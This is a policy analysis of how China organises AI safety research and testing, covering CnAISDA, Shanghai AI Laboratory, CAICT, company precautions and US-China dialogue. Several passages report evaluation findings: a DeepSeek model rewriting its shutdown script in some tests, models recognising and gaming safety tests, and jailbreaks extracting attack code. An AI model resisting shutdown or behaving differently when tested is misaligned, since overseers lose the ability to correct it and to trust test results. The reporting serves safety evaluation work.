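The CAC could stop the company from launching a chatbot in China. An ethics committee could have rejected the project, but only if its members had foreseen the danger before the work began. No ministry would have an obvious routine power to stop the company from publishing the model's weights. The export controls proposed in October 2026 might apply, but the draft treats pathogen technology and AI models separately.

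The state could still stop the release. Police and security officials have broad powers, and few Chinese companies would ignore a call from them, let alone an instruction from a member of the Standing Committee. It is harder to get the finding to someone who understands it and is willing to act. The Biosecurity Law sets up a coordinating group for biological threats and names the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs authorities and the military as members. It does not name the CAC or MIIT, the two agencies that deal most closely with AI developers.

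### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing frontier models often have no power over the companies that build them, while officials with that power lack the skills to evaluate the models. Two of China's testers, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could find that a model is dangerous but could not forbid its release. Both belong to the CnAISDA network.

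The United States has a similar gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the government's deepest expertise in testing frontier models but cannot block them. A June 2026 executive order began setting up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but companies don't have to take part.

The gap varies by risk. For political content it hardly exists, because the CAC writes the test, checks the results and can refuse the filing. For cyberattacks it is narrower than it looks, because the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing. It is widest for biology and loss of control. A serious biological test needs pathogen experts and a secure place to work with dangerous information. Asia Society finds no sign that China's model testers have close ties to the biosecurity agencies, or to police channels that would let them test under classified conditions. In July 2026 the authorities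 began work on a state-led safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the risks it addresses.

The government could narrow the gap without creating a new agency. In November, Wang proposed that departments recognise each other's regulatory results. He did not mention frontier testing, and the idea may be meant mainly to spare companies repeated inspections. But if it were applied to dangerous capabilities, the CAC could refuse a filing based on a biological test that it could not have run itself.

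## Who leads China's AI safety research and testing?

No single institution leads this work. CnAISDA represents China in meetings with foreign AI safety institutes, but there is no public sign that it has tested a model. Its members do research and testing separately, and so do several bodies outside it. Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team, while CAICT has close ties to industry and MIIT.

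### Rival bids in 2024

According to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Chinese experts who attended such meetings began to want an institute for China.

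At a June 2024 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. In July, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent computer scientists at Tsinghua University, called for one that could join the growing international network. The Third Plenum decision, released the same month, included a clause on AI oversight that some people took as a sign that the leadership might agree.

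Several groups then sought the role of national AI safety institute. A Shanghai group launched in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, followed in September. It shortened its English name to Beijing-AISI, using the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, and Britain's institute visited it in October. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, by Elmgren and Guest, described the two bodies as "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level".

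The name was also contested. In September, Zeng presented a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he described as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that a website with the same Chinese name had appeared by then. The site did not identify any person or organisation behind it, and weeks later well-placed experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its institute.

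In November the foreign institutes held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, which included Kenya and Singapore, but some Chinese scientists attended parts of the meeting as individuals.

Elmgren and Guest offered several explanations for the delay. Institutions were competing for control, and there may have been similar disputes inside the government. Chinese leaders might not have wanted to copy an American and British invention. They might also have feared founding an institute to join a Western-led group and then being refused membership. The evidence is strongest for competition between institutions, because outsiders could see the rival bodies and websites. The other two explanations are plausible guesses about what officials were thinking.

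CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, and the association held its launch on 11 February at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), introduced it there as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

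CnAISDA's founding document focused more on extreme risks than those of some foreign counterparts. France and India had announced their own networks a few weeks earlier without discussing whether people could keep advanced AI under control. CnAISDA called for scientific agreement on red lines and for warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human survival. It wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for consultation, with AI safety institutes sharing their methods alongside it. The document addressed these proposals to the world and gave CnAISDA no task inside China.

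### Eight members and no visible staff

CnAISDA has eight members, all of which existed before it did.

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's address and telephone number, policy experts, and Andrew Yao's research teams |
| Peking University | Research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Model development, conferences and foreign contacts |
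| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Model development and the most advanced safety testing |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Help in organising the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's research on AI ethics and safety |
| CAICT, under MIIT | Product tests, standards and industry pledges |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under MIIT | Services to government and industry associations |

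CCID is the surprising member because it had done little work on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for more than twenty industry bodies, or that it may represent the interests of AI development among members more interested in safety. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group is a member, although Zeng is listed among CnAISDA's experts through his post at the Academy of Sciences. None of the eight members belongs to the CAC.

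The best-known people in CnAISDA work at Tsinghua. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has written him a public letter of praise. In 2024 he told a Shanghai audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee that wrote China's 2021 ethical norms for AI.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has done the most to present CnAISDA to the public, although its website did not list her. In an article on the launch, she argued for international cooperation on catastrophic risks, but she also defended open models in a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. She accepted that criminals might find open models easier to misuse, but said that outsiders could also find their faults more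 easily. Her argument supports a safety goal and also suits China's AI industry.

CnAISDA's relationship with the government is unclear. I-AIIG wrote at the launch that CnAISDA's members had founded it with the government's support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who runs a research centre under the NDRC, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Singer and colleagues had already suggested that the NDRC might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance makes that more likely. But he did not announce any authority for CnAISDA to inspect models or obtain information from companies.

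Singer and colleagues put the British institute's starting budget at £50 million a year, with more than 100 full-time staff, but found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. In October 2025 the same researchers wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had none of these, and no website in Chinese.

These figures show how little CnAISDA can do by itself. To test a new model for biological risks, for example, it would have to persuade a member to do the work. The figures are a poor measure of how much safety research China does, because CnAISDA's members have their own laboratories and budgets.

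Geopolitechs, whose author attended the Paris summit, described CnAISDA as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The author thought CnAISDA was unlikely to test models soon, because testing would depend on China's complicated system of AI regulation.

### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

CnAISDA's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, lists safety before development and replaces "research network" with "association".

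Singer and colleagues think the reversal may be deliberate, so that foreign safety institutes see safety first and Chinese officials see development first, as in the most common form of the policy phrase. They also suggest that the word "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

It is reasonable to guess that the word order was meant to send a message to foreigners, but CnAISDA's own hosts have not used it consistently. I-AIIG's English account of the launch has "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" further down. In March 2026 the institute again put development first, in an English notice about a visit by foreign researchers.

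The word "network" is more informative because it accurately describes the structure. The name also pairs safety with development, following the official philosophy. Geopolitechs suspected that this pairing might conceal that the members lacked unified leadership and that the government had not yet decided what it wanted.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI-45° Law

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute that builds its own large models, including the InternLM family. This gives its testers an advantage, because people who have trained a large model understand its inner workings and know how later adjustments can hide or weaken an ability. This knowledge is hard to gain by questioning another developer's chatbot.

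The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform that compares models on hundreds of tests. Its safety tests include SALAD-Bench, which checks whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and also covers manipulation and toxic content. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the American research institute IAPS, recommended that foreign institutes partner with the laboratory on technical research, even though safety was not its stated purpose.

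Its director, Zhou Bowen, presented the "AI-45° Law" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Despite its name, it is a proposal that safety should improve in proportion to capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, AI would advance along the 45-degree diagonal. If capability rises faster than safety, the path drops below the diagonal, and Zhou proposes that developers then put more work into safety or slow down on capability.

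This idea expresses the principle of "equal weight on development and security" as a graph, which may help explain its appeal to officials. Huo, from the NDRC's research centre, praised it in 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

The graph has the same weakness as the phrase, since its two goals have no common unit. A developer could stay on the diagonal by measuring safety generously. Staying on it also wouldn't guarantee that the danger is acceptable, since a model could become much better at refusing harmful requests and still do great damage the few times it failed.

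Zhou's proposal also included yellow lines, which give early warning of a danger, and red lines, which mark dangers that developers should not accept. These lines are more useful in practice because testers can check a model against a particular line without measuring its overall safety.

In July 2025 the laboratory turned the lines into a detailed framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the dangers that the framework covers:

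- cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without control
- deception and scheming by a model
- models that copy themselves or collude with each other

Under the framework, a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, runs tests, reduces the risks and decides who is responsible for them. A technical report published with it applied this method to 18 leading models. Chinese testers had previously paid little attention to most of these risks. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, a program written by the British institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese and Western testing were converging.

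The laboratory has also tried to make individual tests more realistic. In 2025 it worked with two other Chinese institutions on PACEbench, in which models try to attack networks of several computers, some with real defences. Seven leading models managed some simple attacks but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past the defences. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion is now out of date, because it predates Claude Mythos and the other models that prompted Chen Yixin's warning of September 2026. The benchmark is still useful because testers can run it on each new generation of models.

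Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, rate the laboratory's skill highly but doubt that it could act as a national testing authority. Paul Triolo, who wrote the part on safety, points out that it builds models, depends on government support, does commercial work and might have to judge its competitors' products. He found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. Building models is the laboratory's greatest technical strength, but it also makes the laboratory a rival to the companies it would test, and they might reasonably hesitate to give it unreleased models.

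Zhou has a more promising route to influence through standards. In 2026 he became chair of a national standards group whose vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for testing information security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they appear and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Unlike CnAISDA, the group brings model testers together with police and network security specialists. A few days after the meeting, TC260 included agent safety and a way of grading organisations' safety capability among its priorities for the year. In July a researcher from the laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" to foreign visitors. If the standards group adopts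 such work, companies may have to take notice of the laboratory even though it has no authority over them.

### CAICT and the new benchmark

CAICT's tests are closer to the everyday work of Chinese regulation. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", among other things. One of its tests also appears to check whether models demand rights for themselves. CAICT has cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI "taking over" as a reason for testing.

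In November 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The testers checked for ordinary faults, such as broken code, and whether the models would help with attacks. They rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

The models did poorly on misuse tests. Testers without expert knowledge got working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. They refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks to get round their safeguards.

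The models gave beginners working attack code about a third of the time. Their overall rating of "medium" seems mild given that result, but it combines several kinds of test and does not measure how much damage the code could do against a well-defended target. The assessment also shows that a body under MIIT will publish unflattering results about leading Chinese companies by name, which is valuable because regulators in China keep many of their own tests private.

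At the same time, CAICT published a scheme for ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over a future human-level AI gets medium-to-low priority. CAICT accepts that the harm would be extremely severe but thinks it is unlikely in the near term and that the technology is immature.

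A government with few testers has to set priorities, but ranking a danger lower because the technology is immature keeps it a low priority until the technology arrives, when there may be little time left to prepare. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Ten months later, however, TC260 wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, so CAICT's ranking may have quickly become outdated.

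Concordia AI found no discussion in the November report of the risk that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This omission is harder to explain, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned of that risk in July 2025. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

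In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another MIIT body but not a member of CnAISDA, invited companies and experts to help build a separate safety benchmark for generative AI. It argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform.

According to Chen's article in the South China Morning Post, the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will feed a model many varied inputs to find failures, under human oversight. The tests will include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards.

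The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The centre probably based it on the national standard that the CAC applies to chatbot filings, which also lists 31 risks in five groups. If so, the benchmark will make compliance tests more thorough and consistent, but it will not add tests for risks from weapons or loss of control. Better jailbreak tests would still help against serious misuse, because a trick that makes a model give a banned political answer may also make it give instructions for an attack.

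MIIT therefore has two bodies developing safety tests for large models, one inside CnAISDA and one outside. They may divide the work, but the new centre's complaint about existing frameworks suggests it saw CAICT's tests as insufficient, or at least wanted its own benchmark.

### The other researchers in Beijing

Beijing-AISI is still active, although it did not become China's national institute. It appears to test Chinese models. Zeng's group has produced ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents, AI in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks.

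Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge also led the group that wrote the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The group proposed a system centred on the United Nations, in which countries would share testing tools, warn each other of dangers and have procedures for stopping risky experiments or withdrawing a model. The CAC organises the conference, so Zeng can reach the main regulator without going through CnAISDA. However, official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety, which suggests that the politicians gave it much less attention than the experts did.

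People from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence contributed to the same report. Chinese AI safety researchers inside and outside CnAISDA evidently work together, and Zeng remained connected to them after losing the 2024 contest.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence builds advanced models, but it has contributed to safety mainly by bringing people together. Its yearly conference has included sessions on AI safety with Chinese and foreign speakers, and it has been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. It has also worked with Singapore on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has predicted that people will be unable to control AI physically once it surpasses them in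 thinking and perception. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The listing discourages Americans from technical cooperation with the academy, one of the Chinese laboratories most interested in such cooperation, though it does not forbid conversation.

Concordia AI is not part of any ministry. It wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models, and launched the platform's second version in July 2026. Its newsletter is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese safety work. Concordia AI knows this work closely partly because it takes part in it, so when it praises the laboratory's framework, it is also assessing its own work.

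Bodies in both Shanghai and Beijing build technical tools and work on which risks matter and how to govern them. Triolo sees a clearer division of labour, in which Shanghai builds the tools and Beijing decides on risks and governance. This is partly right, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest testing platform, while I-AIIG and Zeng's institute write more about policy. But CAICT tests coding models in Beijing, and Yao's team at Tsinghua is developing automated tests for frontier AI. The most detailed Chinese statement of which risks should count as red lines came from the Shanghai laboratory. No one is responsible for dividing the testing between the two cities.

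### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

CnAISDA's largest public event after Paris was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. It was the first main session at the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. Hinton, Yao and Bengio spoke, along with an executive vice mayor of Shanghai and Huo from the NDRC's research centre. Yu also gave his warning about weapons there.

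The session produced CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which revised the voluntary company pledge from December 2024. CnAISDA's members issued it together, but the text names CAICT, the member that had already begun the work, as the body in charge. CAICT promised to follow up with the companies through disclosure and testing.

Later activity was quieter. In March 2026, experts from CnAISDA joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign group that studies frontier AI governance and international agreements on extreme risks, according to I-AIIG (2026). On 18 July, during the 2026 World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting with more than 70 participants, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore and South Korea, and science officials from foreign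 embassies.

I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes talks on risk assessment, safety standards and international cooperation. The event had a more technical title than the 2025 session. Yao named three main dangers: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a decline in people's own ability to think. He also described his team's progress on automated testing. Participants then discussed what role AI safety research institutions should have. CnAISDA had not settled its own role after 17 months.

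A smaller, private meeting may suit frank technical discussion better than a public session with speeches, so the change of format does not necessarily mean that CnAISDA has lost standing. The meeting shows that it can still gather foreign experts to discuss its members' research. But the new tests presented that evening came from Tsinghua, and the maturity model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA's public record consists of meetings, a founding statement and a set of pledges. CnAISDA has not announced a joint testing programme, a shared database of results or a procedure for warning the government about a dangerous model.

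### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced it?

On 26 July 2025, the same day as CnAISDA's session, Premier Li Qiang proposed a much more ambitious platform for AI diplomacy, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a provisional base in Shanghai. TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) reported that WAICO would strengthen global governance and respond to the needs of developing countries. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, but AI Safety in China still found few details about it at the time.

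Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is not part of the UN system. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

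WAICO has so far not made CnAISDA redundant as China's representative abroad, though it could easily have done so, since it has a treaty, member governments and Xi's personal backing. CnAISDA held its July 2026 meeting two days after WAICO was founded, and I-AIIG's account of the meeting still describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with AI safety institutions around the world.

CnAISDA connects research institutions, while WAICO's members are governments. No major Western democracy was among WAICO's founders, so it gives China no direct access to the British or American institute. Alvin Wang Graylin describes WAICO's main work as providing training, infrastructure and access to computing for developing countries. A scientist who wants to compare tests for biological risk would still have more reason to contact Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

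This could change as WAICO develops. One of its original aims was to strengthen "coordinated governance", which is broad enough to include safety standards or shared tests. Graylin suggests that countries outside WAICO could take part in its technical work on evaluation standards. Its first programme of work, which was still to come when he wrote in July, will show whether it will take on that role. If WAICO takes up testing, CnAISDA's members could supply the experts, and CnAISDA would have less to do.

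Other channels already limit CnAISDA's role. In London in 2026, Yao and other Tsinghua experts signed an International Dialogues on AI Safety declaration on AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Chinese and American governments also discuss AI directly, in a dialogue they began in September 2026.

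## What difference does divided leadership make in practice?

In China, several bodies share AI safety research and testing, and none is in charge. This divided leadership should matter most when a company is about to release a powerful model and when a foreign government wants to discuss one. It has had visible effects in both cases, but they are easy to overstate, because weak rules, a shortage of advanced chips and rivalry with the United States would cause some of the same problems even if one body led.

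### Who tests a Chinese model before release?

The CAC's provincial offices test chatbots for forbidden content before they are released to the public. Each developer decides whether to test for risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, whom to ask to run the tests, and what to publish.

Most developers have published very little about safety. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had a result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

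The 3.6% figure probably understates how common frontier testing is. Many of the 857 models were presumably small or early ones that posed little danger, and companies may have tested others privately. The figure of nine is more worrying, because if a company publishes its test results after releasing a model's weights, outsiders learn about any danger too late to object to the release.

Some Western companies are also reluctant to answer questions about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven outside reviewers grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The industry as a whole scored worst on existential safety. The institute's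 earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks, and criticised outside reviews across the industry as "far from independent".

Foreign governments also test Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. CAISI can test open-weight models without Beijing's permission because anyone can download them, but it usually has to wait until they are released.

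### What have independent tests found?

Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform repeatedly runs the same tests on many companies' models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracked 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its staff use standard benchmarks and attack the models to look for weaknesses.

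In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve if the models' dangerous abilities grow faster. Some of the tests may also have changed in the new version, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

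These trends are weak evidence about Chinese institutions, because the platform also covers American models. But no Chinese rule requires a developer or an official to act when a model crosses Concordia AI's threshold.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, gives a more detailed picture of one model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee agreed in advance, but it had no part in designing the tests and could not change or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are extra protections around a model.

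The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the leading open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software weaknesses, but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it scored above human baselines on some tests and could make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

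The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards. Adding guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would allow a shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The guardrail results matter a great deal for an open model because DeepSeek can put guardrails around its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Concordia AI concludes that a less capable model may still be riskier to deploy.

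The shutdown figures call for some caution, because the model often recognised well-known tests of this kind as tests, and it might behave better or worse when it believes the situation is real. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing almost as often as American models. An earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro model wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

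The assessment shows that a Chinese company can get a serious outside evaluation without a national institute. But DeepSeek chose its own examiner, which could test the model only through a programming interface. If "0813" in the model's name means 13 August, the results came out 15 weeks later. Although DeepSeek may have seen evidence of the risks earlier, users and regulators could not read the assessment until late November.

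The pressure for such work may also come from abroad. DeepSeek may have had European rules in mind when it commissioned the assessment, since "systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of very capable general-purpose models, but the wording is weak evidence for this. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need.

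### What precautions have companies taken?

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had the same base as GLM-5.2, but further training had more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software weaknesses. Z.ai acknowledged in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The company delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

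*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners for two weeks, then released the weights under a permissive licence. It contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting weaknesses. Once Z.ai had released the weights, it could no longer control who used the model.

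Even so, two weeks of outside testing before release is better than none. Z.ai seems to have acted on a warning sign in its own results, although no published rule required it to. But it chose its testing partners, the length of the delay and the standard the model had to meet. A national institute could have offered a common set of tests, and perhaps information about current attacks that private security firms do not have.

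ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety in August (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October its research unit, Seed, set up a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, which combines Seed's Responsible AI team with some members of its chatbot team (Lü, *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, 2026). The Seed department works on keeping AI agents acting as humans intend and on preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

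ByteDance's Seed would be the first frontier laboratory in China with a department for advanced AI risks, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed also began a worldwide search for ten researchers. The head of the department, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. This should give the safety researchers early access to new models, but Wu is also responsible for building those models. Outsiders can better judge the department once it publishes test results or delays a release.

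DeepSeek has gone further on paper. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that, around the start of December, the company published a policy for managing systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

Divided leadership has not prevented companies from taking precautions. Z.ai delayed a release, ByteDance built an internal team, and DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator and wrote a policy. But nobody has told these companies what level of danger should stop a release, so outsiders cannot easily tell which one is being most careful.

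### Is it useful to have several testers?

There are good reasons to have more than one institute testing AI models. CAICT found that leading Chinese coding models often gave beginners working attack code. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model without safeguards sometimes rewrote the script meant to shut it down. A single institute with one set of tests might have missed either problem. Varied tests become more valuable as models get better at recognising familiar ones, because a model that recognises one benchmark may still behave naturally in another.

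Having more than one testing body also gives safety researchers several ways to reach the leadership. CAICT can go through MIIT, Zeng Yi has links to the CAC's conference, and Tsinghua's experts advise the State Council. If one ministry ignores a warning, another may listen. This benefit is plausible but hard to confirm, because the public cannot see which warnings reach senior leaders.

One visible drawback of divided leadership is duplicated work. Two bodies under MIIT are developing tests for large models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and Concordia AI have their own. Some overlap helps check results. But few people can design a good test for biological risk, and a country gains little if several teams write similar chatbot tests while none has secure access to pathogen experts.

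The lack of a common threshold is a more serious problem. CAICT gives models ratings such as "medium" risk, TC260 has five levels, Shanghai AI Laboratory has yellow and red lines, and Concordia AI has its own indices. A developer whose model does badly on one scale can point to a better result on another. If two testers disagree about whether a model is safe to release, no one has the job of deciding between them.

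China could keep the benefits of variety without this drawback if one body set the threshold and settled disagreements while several laboratories continued to compete over methods. Those benefits therefore support having several testers, but they are only a weak argument for having no leader.

### Who has spoken for China in talks with the United States?

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua centre on international security have held regular unofficial talks on AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits these talks with helping to prepare the first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. The unofficial talks also continued when the official ones did not, which is a practical benefit of having several channels.

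A former American official quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that China initially gave the idea of AI talks "a cold shoulder" because it was unhappy about export controls and growing competition in AI. Chinese leaders later decided that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that they had little to lose by talking.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to the Geneva meeting to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Endowment thinks the meeting made no meaningful progress.

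Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) gives the Geneva talks more credit, linking them to the agreement later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. The two judgements are compatible because diplomats can negotiate a pledge about nuclear weapons without testing a model. They need specialists, however, to compare ways to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

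The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. They agreed to a new dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced it on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a broader agenda when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

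The first talks took place about 18 weeks after the summit, and by then trade officials had taken over. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the AI discussions as part of economic and trade consultations. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce then announced that the first dialogue had taken place.

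| Occasion | Who spoke for China | What they could do about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign policy experts | Pass on concerns |
| After the Beijing summit, May 2026 | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Announce the dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng, then the Ministry of Commerce | Restrict exports of AI technology, and raise problems with senior leaders |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Xi | Order any agency to act |

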